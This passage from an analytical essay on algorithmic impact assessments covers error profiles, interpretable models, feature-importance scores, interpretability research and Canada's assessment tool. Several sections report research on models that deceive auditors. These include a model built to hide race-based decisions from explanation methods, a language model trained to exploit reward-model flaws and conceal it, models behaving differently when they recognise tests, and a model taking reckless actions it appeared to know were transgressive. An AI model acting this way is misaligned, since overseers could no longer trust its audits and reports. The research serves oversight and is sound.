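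The applicant learns how often refusals like hers were wrong. Of the model's 600 refusals of people born abroad, 150 were wrong, or one in four, compared with one in eight for people born in the country. That gives her a good reason to appeal, but she still does not know which document would have changed her result. The figures also do not show how the model will treat applicants of a kind missing from the 2,000 files, such as refugees from a war that began last month.

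All of this depends on knowing who really qualified. The office does not know this for every case, or it would not need a model. It can re-examine a random sample of cases, which is slow but fairly reliable. Using the provider's test data is faster but can mislead badly. If past caseworkers wrongly refused people born abroad, the data will list those refusals as correct, and a model that repeats them will score well. Cofone and Strandburg see a similar fault in COMPAS, whose designers treated rearrest as the sign of reoffending, although racial bias affects whom the police arrest. This weakens their own suggestion that equal error profiles are reasonable grounds for thinking a system unbiased, because that holds only if someone has measured the errors against reliable answers.

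### When the figures should lead to further disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg use error profiles to decide who owes an explanation, and different patterns call for different responses. They do not treat a gap between groups as proof of illegal discrimination, so they avoid much of the long dispute over which statistical definition of fairness is correct.

| Pattern of errors | Possible explanation | Response |
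|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind, in every group | Careful design | Little need to check the design; limit disclosure only for specific reasons |
| Many of both kinds | Too little effort, or a deliberately rough first sorting | Demand a justification, and usually wide disclosure |
| A moderate number, alike across groups | A fair balance of cost and quality, or too little effort | Check, above all where the people affected have little influence |
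| Far more of one kind than the other | A choice that society would endorse, or one that suits the decision-maker | Demand a justification for the imbalance |
| More for one group, or in a different direction | Neglect, bias or missing data | Presume that further disclosure is due unless the decision-maker can justify the gap |

It can be right to make one kind of error more often than another. Criminal courts, at least in principle, would rather let ten guilty people go than punish one innocent person. Cofone and Strandburg think that wrongly denying a family food stamps almost certainly does more harm than wrongly granting them, and the same surely applies to rent support. If most of the housing office's errors were wrongful refusals, it would have to justify that imbalance even if every group fared alike. They also cite the crime-prediction program PredPol, whose predictions were false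 alarms more than 99 per cent of the time. They argue that a police department will complain to the vendor if such a program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say.

In the worked example, the burden would now fall on the housing office. It might answer that it had few past cases from people born abroad and that collecting more would be expensive. This could be true, but Cofone and Strandburg want the public or an oversight body, rather than the office, to decide whether the expense is worthwhile, because the office would bear the cost while others would get most of the benefit. If the office had no good answer, it would have to disclose more, such as the inputs it chose and how it validated the model.

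If the office has never calculated an error profile, Cofone and Strandburg consider that a warning sign, and regulators might forbid it to keep using the model until it has one. In the meantime, regulators can look at outcomes. From payment records alone, they could see that the office granted 60 per cent of applications from one group and 40 per cent from the other. The gap might exist because fewer people in the second group qualified, but it is large enough that the office should have to show this is the reason.

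Cofone and Strandburg say that experts and politicians in each field should decide how few errors count as "few". Until someone does, an office can describe almost any result as moderate. The scheme also requires the office to know who belongs to which group, but many organisations do not record birthplace or ethnicity, and those that want to start may face privacy objections.

### What each audience should receive

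Disclosure can be limited in both content and audience. Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the general public as the gold standard, and would have decision-makers publish at least the system's error profile, the distribution of outcomes across groups, and statistics on how well the training and test data represent the people affected. They also see little risk in publishing the system's intended uses and the plan for monitoring it. They warn that a general description is not enough. For example, a company can say that its hiring model respects "fairness" without revealing that most of the training data came from men.

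The useful information for applicants is whatever helps them correct an error or meet the criteria, such as the fact that the model misreads a certain kind of payslip. Some of this information might also help people cheat, and fine detail about the design might help competitors. Where these risks are real, more detailed material can go to those who represent the public's interest and who must keep it confidential, such as independent auditors, an expert agency that receives impact assessments, or a court that restricts who may see the evidence. Code should go to them regardless of the risk, because most citizens could not use it. Disclosure can also happen in stages, with more required only if the previous stage has raised doubts.

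These go-betweens have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the company it audits has the same problem as Selbst's outside assessors, and a government agency is a better check on a private lender than on another arm of government. The work also requires two kinds of expertise that seldom go together. Someone who understands training data, for example, may know nothing about housing law. But the arrangement at least sends the findings to someone who can act on them. Data & Society similarly considers impact assessment promising because it combines an account of harms with a way to identify who must put them right.

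### Whether outsiders are at a disadvantage

Some scholars argue that technical opacity can help auditors by narrowing the gap between them and a system's engineers. Programmers who write a large piece of software by hand know what each part is for, even if they lose track of some details, so an outsider who receives a million lines of their code starts far behind. The engineers who train a neural network cannot read its weights any better than an auditor can, so an outsider with equal access to the training process is at little disadvantage.

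Much of the code for training a model consists of standard functions from public software libraries, and engineers often write little code for a particular project. Its data makes the model distinctive. A small team of auditors could therefore examine how a company collected, cleaned and labelled the data, whereas reading a large program would take far more people. Training also usually happens on different machines from those that run the finished product, so auditors can examine training separately. And a company that uses publicly available methods has a weaker claim that an audit would expose its secrets.

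The argument is sound for the weights, and it undermines the excuse that outsiders could not make sense of an opaque model anyway. But insiders also know which versions failed, which labels a contractor rushed and what complaints came in after release, and they can run more tests whenever they like. "Equal access" would have to include all of that. The argument also fits a housing office's model better than the largest chatbots, whose developers closely guard their training methods and data.

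### Systems without a definable error

The rent-support model outputs yes or no on one question, and experienced caseworkers can mostly agree on the right answer. A general-purpose model produces text, and an AI agent built on one may carry out a long series of actions. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her. The reply may be correct in every sentence but omit the deadline for objecting. Two lawyers grading the reply might disagree about whether it contains an error, and if it does, there is no obvious way to classify the error as a false positive or a false negative.

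Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that error profiles come mainly from systems that classify or score people, but they maintain that their framework also covers generative systems and agents if someone supplies equivalent measures. They suggest checking whether outputs consistently lean in one direction, having auditors assess accuracy, or comparing calibration across groups. (A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.) They only name these measures, though they analyse yes-or-no decisions pattern by pattern.

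An error rate also needs a defined set of cases. The housing office can say "2 of every 10 qualified applicants" because it knows who applied. A chatbot's provider cannot know in advance who will ask what. If testers write 1,000 legal questions and find serious faults in 20 answers, the 2 per cent error rate applies to the testers' questions, and frightened tenants may ask very different ones. With an agent, auditors would also have to decide whether to count a wrong step that the system later corrected.

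Much of this difficulty disappears when a deployer uses a general-purpose model for a narrow task. If the housing office used one to grant or refuse applications, its caseworkers could re-examine 2,000 files as before, however many weights the model had. The office could publish an error profile that the model's provider could not calculate. The provider could still disclose its choices, its tests and the uses it advises against. For a chatbot that answers whatever tenants ask, however, neither the office nor the provider could yet publish figures as informative as the 10 and 30 per cent in the worked example.

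## The case that the model must be made understandable first

Some researchers want a model to be understood before anyone assesses it, because an assessor who doesn't know what the model has learned can hardly know where it will go wrong. Some of them would replace opaque models with interpretable ones for decisions about people. Nobody can yet build an interpretable replacement for the models behind chatbots, so other researchers are trying to work out what happens inside them.

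### Replacing the opaque model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for replacing opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She criticises post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for an opaque model's output afterwards. Rudin argues that such an explanation can never match the model completely, because if it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading the explanation of her own case cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

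Rudin offers as an alternative a short list of rules that a computer learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the software in the Loomis case, which uses a questionnaire with more than 130 items. An impact assessment could print the whole list. Readers would see at once that it predicts a new arrest for every 19-year-old male defendant, even one with no earlier offence, and many would object.

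Reading a model can also expose a danger that test results do not show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but another program trained on the same records had learned a readable rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which saved them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, since it might have learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned. An error profile would not have warned them, because the records correctly listed most of the asthmatics as survivors.

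Rudin proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. As a weaker alternative, she would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. This weaker rule would fit easily into an impact assessment. Selbst already wants developers to record the alternatives they tried, and under Rudin's weaker rule the record would have to include an interpretable model, such as a points table, and its results. If the housing office's opaque model was right in 82 per cent of cases and the points table in 81, the office would have to defend using an opaque model to gain one percentage point of accuracy.

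### What readability costs in accuracy

For tables of facts about people, an understandable model is often almost as accurate as an opaque one. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions. The formula was right about 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent. Rearrest is hard to predict from anyone's record, so very different models reach similar accuracy. Rudin generalises from cases like this, arguing that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. For any particular data set, this is a guess until somebody has looked for the simple model, which takes heavy computation and people who know the subject. Rudin adds that companies have little reason to look, because they profit from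 a model's secrecy.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) complicate the case for interpretable models in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They compared opaque and interpretable models in two areas of public policy. They tested people's understanding of each model by asking them to anticipate its output, identify the fact that most affected that output, and say how well they felt they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding. They also did not find that people understood the supposedly interpretable models better, and extra information about a model could make people do worse.

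The result gives an office less reason to expect its caseworkers to supervise a model better because they could, in principle, read it. It matters less for an assessor. She can't go through a million weights line by line, but she can spend a week doing that with a points table and may find something like the asthma rule.

Rudin's argument works best where every column of the data already has a meaning, such as income or age. A language model starts from fragments of words and has to produce whatever sentence a user might need, drawing on patterns from trillions of words. Nobody has built a model that does this comparably well and whose calculation a person can follow. An office can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the language model a smaller job, such as copying the income figure from a scanned payslip, and letting the five written rules decide. A caseworker can then check the figure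 against the payslip, and the applicant can dispute the rule. This does not help the tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her.

### How a feature-importance score works

Developers who keep an opaque model often explain its outputs with post-hoc importance scores, which are supposed to measure how much each input contributed. A popular kind uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

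Suppose the housing office's model gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff send every application above 50 to an investigator. One applicant scores 80. She differs from a typical applicant in two ways: she has lived at her address for only three months, and her wages vary. The developer runs the model on four versions of her file.

| Time at address | Wages | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
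| Typical | Steady | 10 |
| Three months | Steady | 20 |
| Typical | Irregular | 30 |
| Three months | Irregular | 80 |

The method has to divide 70 points, the difference between her score and the typical one. The developer starts from the typical file and puts in her real facts one at a time. If the address goes in first, it adds 10 points and the wages then add 60. If the wages go in first, they add 20 and the address adds 50. Each fact's importance is its average over the two orders, which is 30 for the address and 40 for the wages. For *n* facts the formula is

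φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*f*(facts before *i*, and *i*) − *f*(facts before *i*)],

where *f* is the model's output, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, and facts that have not yet gone in keep their typical values. Fifty facts would require more than a quadrillion versions of the file, so in practice software estimates the scores from a sample.

The arithmetic is correct, but the applicant would probably misread the result. If she is told that her address accounts for 30 of her 80 points, she will expect that a longer stay there would have lowered her score to 50, when it would have lowered it to 30. The score depends mainly on the combination of her short stay and irregular wages, which two separate numbers cannot express. The result also depends on whom the developer treats as typical. If she is compared with someone whose wages are also irregular, the starting score is 30 and her address accounts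 for all 50 remaining points. The office could give her either explanation for the same model.

Some of the artificial files may describe people who could not exist. If the method varies age and time at the address separately, it will run the model on a twenty-year-old who has lived in her flat for thirty years. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, named after two widely used explanation methods. They built a model that decided by race when it received real records but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial one. The explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule. A vendor could do the same to get a favourable assessment.

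Another type of post-hoc explanation is a simple model fitted to the opaque model's outputs. Rudin objects that the simple model may rely on different facts from the opaque one. When ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a simple formula, race mattered in the formula, so they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age in a way the formula was too simple to capture.

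Developers have no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations of a model. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that data scientists commonly run several explanation methods and tend to favour one partly because it best matches their intuition. An assessor who chooses an explanation for that reason will conclude that the model works as she expected.

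In the United States, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, said that lenders had to comply even if their technology was too complicated to understand. It added that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. O'Shaughnessy thinks the rules had already made lenders more cautious and may have led them to prefer interpretable models for important decisions. He thinks post-hoc explanations are better suited to banks' internal reviews, where staff combine several inconclusive tests and independent colleagues challenge the results. The housing office could use them in the same way. A high score for time at the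 address would be a good reason to check whether that factor is standing in for birth abroad, though it wouldn't establish why an applicant was refused.

### Looking for concepts inside a network

An importance score uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers computed in between. When a network runs, each of its units, or neurons, outputs a number called its activation. Researchers look for activations, alone or in combination, that track something a person can name, such as a mention of eviction. They run the network on many texts, collect the texts that activate a neuron most, and label what those texts have in common. Then they test the label by switching the neuron off, or turning it up, and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. This test matters most to an assessor, because a neuron can be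 active whenever a text mentions eviction without affecting the model's output.

For several years most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to label. One famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns from a long dictionary:

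*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₘdₘ*.

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly its pattern is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing *x* badly and for using many patterns at once, so almost every *f* is zero for any given text. Researchers then label the patterns instead of the neurons.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present a method that produces words directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for concepts that a language model could put into words, whether or not it does. Their technique links internal patterns to particular words using the Jacobian, which describes how much each output would shift if each internal number changed slightly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that such a pattern can be active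 without the word appearing in the model's text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in ordinary English, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, but nothing in the training rewards them for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, and an assessor would have to do the same.

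In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that importance scores, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can yield plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, because their weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity related to human emotions because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. An impact assessment could meet part of this demand with little extra work by reporting what the same method found in an untrained copy of the model.

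### Auditors who searched for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find something harmful that they did not know about in advance. The researchers first gave a language model a bad objective. Developers often train chatbots with a "reward model", a second model that grades answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers wrote documents about made-up flaws in reward models, such as giving higher grades to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

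Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and well-chosen questions. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

The experiment used a single model whose makers had planted its objective, and four teams are too few to support a success rate. The winners also had two advantages over the fourth team, so their success doesn't show how much they gained from looking inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to isolating that gain. They gave their method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers would not want. These agents did better than agents without the method, and could succeed even when they had no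 access to the training data.

### What system cards take from interpretability

Developers of general-purpose models publish system cards, reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which are the closest thing these models have to an impact assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Much of the evidence comes from behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit, a series of thousands of simulated scenarios, as "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus card, devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to a section on the model's internals. That section appears under a heading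 about the reliability of the alignment assessment, so its main purpose is to help readers judge how far to trust the behavioural tests.

One reason for distrust is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. In the model's audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far internal signs of test awareness were connected to what the model did. A score of 6 or more meant a connection to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

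These figures are useful because nobody could have got them from the model's answers alone, but they are hard to act on. The card, cheema complains, gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reader doesn't know whether to discount the audit's results slightly or heavily. Interpretability tools can help, because researchers can use them to suppress the internal signs of test awareness and run the scenarios again. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, and according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly.

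Interpretability can also help a developer identify what kind of fault to fix. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Clearer instructions might have been enough if the internals had contained no sign of this awareness, but the finding makes that remedy look weaker. It doesn't show how often the actions occur.

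Anthropic's overall judgement rests on much more than interpretability. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One relies on the alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training that the models actually received. The report also lists a limitation, which is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but calls the company's decisions about risk categories "a function of vibes" because it gathers a lot of data and then makes an informal judgement. Four pages on a model's internals would not settle such a judgement by themselves.

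### How much of a network researchers can read

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers did not understand how their own AI systems worked, and he described a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei also wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

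Eighteen months later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the difficulty had been a misunderstanding. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks that he and others misread it. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that these percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

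Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by studying what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, though the texts that activate it seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

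Much of this is compatible with Amodei's complaint, because Cammarata mainly describes the parts and Amodei wants a diagnosis of the whole. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2 per cent of the poles would be some 65,000 that nobody understands, and explaining one answer means following how thousands of understood ones combine. The task also grows with the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only about the strongest 8 per cent of the neurons in the active parts of one model, and its predictions became only 2.9 per cent worse by the usual measure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each fragment of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma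 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

All these measurements come from models whose weights anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) considers it fairly reasonable to expect some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but notes that outsiders cannot know whether it does. According to the same post, researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had yet seen. A label based on the texts researchers happened to collect may not hold in such situations.

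### From a mechanism to a harm

An impact assessment has to state who may be harmed, how, how often, and under which conditions. A label on a neuron doesn't provide this information by itself. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the housing office's model that is active whenever an application includes foreign payslips. They switch it off and run the 2,000 re-examined files through the model again, and the wrongful refusals of qualified people born abroad fall from 150 to 60. The office can now write that the model's handling of foreign payslips causes most of the gap between the two groups, and it knows what to repair. But it could count the wrongful refusals for the error profile only because caseworkers had checked the files by hand.

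Examining a model's internals occasionally changes the description of a risk before anyone is harmed. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then test it with questions it should no longer be able to answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after such training and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that relied on the test and wrote "removed" in its impact assessment would be wrong, and anyone relying on the assessment would underestimate what a skilled attacker might recover. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of adapted models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into the adapted models. However, the neurons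 were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Positive findings like these are easier to defend than a claim that a model is harmless. Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for treating foreign payslips differently by finding that mechanism and demonstrating what it does. To show that it contains no mechanism that would harm applicants, they would have to account for everything in the model, including the parts without labels and the combinations that no test file has triggered. Rudin's three-line rule list is simple enough to check this thoroughly, at least for the calculation itself, but no one can yet do the same for a large language model. An assessor who finds nothing harmful inside one should therefore state where she looked, what method she used, and whether that method has ever found a deliberately planted harm.

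## What completed assessments disclose in practice

Canada is the best place to check these arguments against real documents, because since April 2019 its federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the automated decision systems they use and publish the results. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

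### How the Canadian form produces a risk level

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an official fills in an online questionnaire and software adds up the points. The Secretariat runs the scheme and publishes how answers are scored. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
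|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Nearly two thirds of the points concern the effects on people and the data about them. Under "impact", the official rates the possible effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and reports how long they would last. Under "data", she reports whether the system uses personal information, how confidential it is and where it comes from. The algorithm area includes whether anyone can explain the outputs and whether the model keeps learning while in use.

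A system that scores up to 25 per cent of the maximum is at Level I, one that scores 26 to 50 per cent is at Level II, one that scores 51 to 75 per cent is at Level III, and anything higher is at Level IV. On forms from 2023 and 2024, a department with a Level I system needed no outside review, did not have to tell the public about the system, and only had to publish a general explanation of common results. At Level II, it had to either get an expert to review the system and publish at least a summary of the review, or describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal. It also had to announce in plain language that it used the system, and explain each refusal individually to the applicant, including the main factors in the decision.

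Departments can lower their risk score by reporting safeguards. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures such as audit trails, consultation and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points, or 62, deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose the housing office scores 49 risk points, which is 29.0 per cent of the maximum, or Level II. The deduction lowers its score to 41.65 points, or 24.6 per cent, so it needs no outside review. The office reports these safeguards itself, and the Secretariat tells departments only to be ready to supply evidence on request.

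### What an opaque model adds to the score

The algorithm area accounts for 9 per cent of the risk points. A department that scored all 15 algorithm points would still need 29 points from other areas to reach Level II. The level is therefore a very poor indicator of whether anyone understands the model. There is a case for this weighting, since an opaque model that sorts lost property threatens nobody, while five readable rules can decide who goes to prison.

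The yes-or-no question closest to technical opacity is whether the algorithmic process will be "difficult to interpret or to explain". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now publishes the maximum score for each area but not the points for each question. In an older edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the algorithm area had two questions, on secrecy and on difficulty of explanation, worth six points together, so each was probably worth three. On completed forms from that period, departments got four points for combining data from several sources and another four for connecting the system to other IT systems, so difficulty of explanation apparently counted for less than either.

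Three points can still matter near a boundary. If the housing office has 42 points on the current form, it is at 24.9 per cent and Level I. Three more would put it at 26.6 per cent and Level II, and an outside expert would have to look at the model. Whether the model gets that outside check could depend on how one official interprets "difficult".

The answer could also depend on how much the official has tried to find out. The Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. Two offices could therefore buy the same model and answer differently. One questions the vendor, learns that nobody can explain the model's outputs, and answers yes. The other never asks and, as instructed, answers no. If the question is worth three points, the first office could need a peer review while the second does not. Readers of the published form cannot tell whether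 "no" means that the department checked or that it did not know. The instruction gives departments a motive not to investigate, whereas the old American worst-case rule encouraged agencies to do so.

The instruction makes some sense at the design stage, when officials must fill in the form for the first time but cannot know much about a model that does not exist yet. It is harder to defend for the version they publish before launch, because by then they could have tested the model or questioned its maker.

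The Secretariat revised the questions in 2025 (*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025), and some of the changes bring the form closer to what defenders of process transparency want. Officials now state whether people wrote the system's rules or a model found patterns in data. They describe the model and explain why they chose it, but they need not report how well a simpler model performed, which Rudin would require. They also state whether they tested the system's performance for people of different ages, races and disabilities, whether they found differences, and whether they consider those differences justified. Proper answers to these questions would provide much of an error profile, but an official can describe a difference without giving an error rate.

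One new question, in which officials must classify a model as "discriminative" or "generative", is likely to cause confusion. Its examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two old methods that statisticians call generative because they describe what typical members of each category look like. Most officials will know the word from programs that write text or draw pictures, so when the "generative" box is ticked, a reader will need the written description to work out which meaning the official intended.

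The revised form also lets officials answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people the department serves, whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination, and whether the department consulted those most affected. They must then explain why, much as American agencies once had to explain what information they lacked. But the question about whether a system is difficult to explain still allows only yes or no. The instruction to choose the lowest score for an unknown answer was also still in force in May 2026.

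### A random forest for Employment Insurance

Employment Insurance is Canada's federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, such as from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Most don't change the benefit, so the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases where the model predicted no change and let officers concentrate on the rest.

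Employment and Social Development Canada has published two assessments of this project, both titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, so they are distinguished here by year. According to the Open Government Portal, the government's website for public data, the department released them on 28 June 2023 and 16 April 2024.

The model is a random forest, a collection of often hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions with simple answers, such as whether the claimant had more than one employer. The computer builds each tree from a different random selection of past cases and chooses each question from a random selection of the available facts, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. For a new claim, each tree produces an answer, and the model uses the most common one. Anyone could follow one tree with a pencil, but 500 trees might produce 310 answers of "no change",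 120 of "increase" and 70 of "decrease", each based on its own series of questions.

On both forms, the department answered that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, and so received no points for opacity. In the later section on safeguards, the department answered that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required.

Both answers can be right if "process" means the general method, which is explained two paragraphs above. The other question is about whether the software gives a reason in a particular case. Even a program that applies the housing office's five written rules could print only "pay" or "investigate". Its makers would also have to answer that the system produces no reasons, although anyone could work them out by hand.

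On this reading, however, the question about difficulty is almost useless, because people can also explain the general method of a neural network, and a department could answer "no" for nearly any model. If the question is supposed to pick out opaque systems, it must concern how a model gets from the facts of a claim to its output. In that case, "no" is hard to defend for a forest of ordinary size. The department could have relied on importance scores, but neither form mentions any.

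The answer about difficulty of explanation may have determined the system's level. The system scored 30 points on its 2024 form. The questions on that form closely match the Secretariat's older guidance, which set the maximum at 126, so the score was probably 23.8 per cent, or Level I. Three more points for that answer would have raised it to 26.2 per cent, or Level II.

Even at Level I, the department had to describe in general terms the criteria the system uses to evaluate data. In its answer, it named the unit that developed the model, mentioned consultation with stakeholders and said that the unit had applied a random forest to data from its production systems. A claimant cannot learn from this whether the model uses her wages, her employer or her postcode. The department knew which facts it had put into the model, so technical opacity cannot explain the omission.

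### What a reader can learn from the assessments

The two documents still disclose what the model is for, what kind of model it is and what its three possible outputs are. They also state that an audit trail records each recommendation and the version of the system that made it, that staff can override the model, and that officers check a random sample of the claims it predicts will stay the same. The department admits that it consulted nobody outside the federal government, did not analyse the data for differences by gender and other characteristics, and had not published its documented procedures for testing the data for bias.

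The most informative answer is the department's 2023 estimate of how much a claimant would lose in what it considered the worst case, where the model labels a claim "no change" although the claimant is owed a higher benefit. The department estimated a median loss of $300 and an average of $900. Since the average is three times the median, some people in this position would lose well over $900. The department could estimate these amounts from past claims without explaining how the model works. The 2024 assessment describes the same worst case but omits both amounts.

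It also left out a figure that readers need to judge the model's accuracy. In 2024 the department gave a figure of 90 per cent for how often the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits". That is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 10 per cent of recalculations change anything, according to the 2023 assessment. Suppose the model sorts 40,000 claims, of which 4,000 should change. The 90 per cent could mean at least three things.

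| Possible meaning of "90 per cent" | Result for 40,000 claims |
|---|---|
| The model recognises 90 per cent of the claims that need no change | It correctly closes 32,400 of 36,000, and may wrongly close any number of the other 4,000 |
| Of the claims it labels "no change", 90 per cent need none | One closed claim in ten is wrong, as if the department had closed claims at random |
| It labels 90 per cent of all claims correctly | It is right 36,000 times, as often as a program that labels every claim "no change" |

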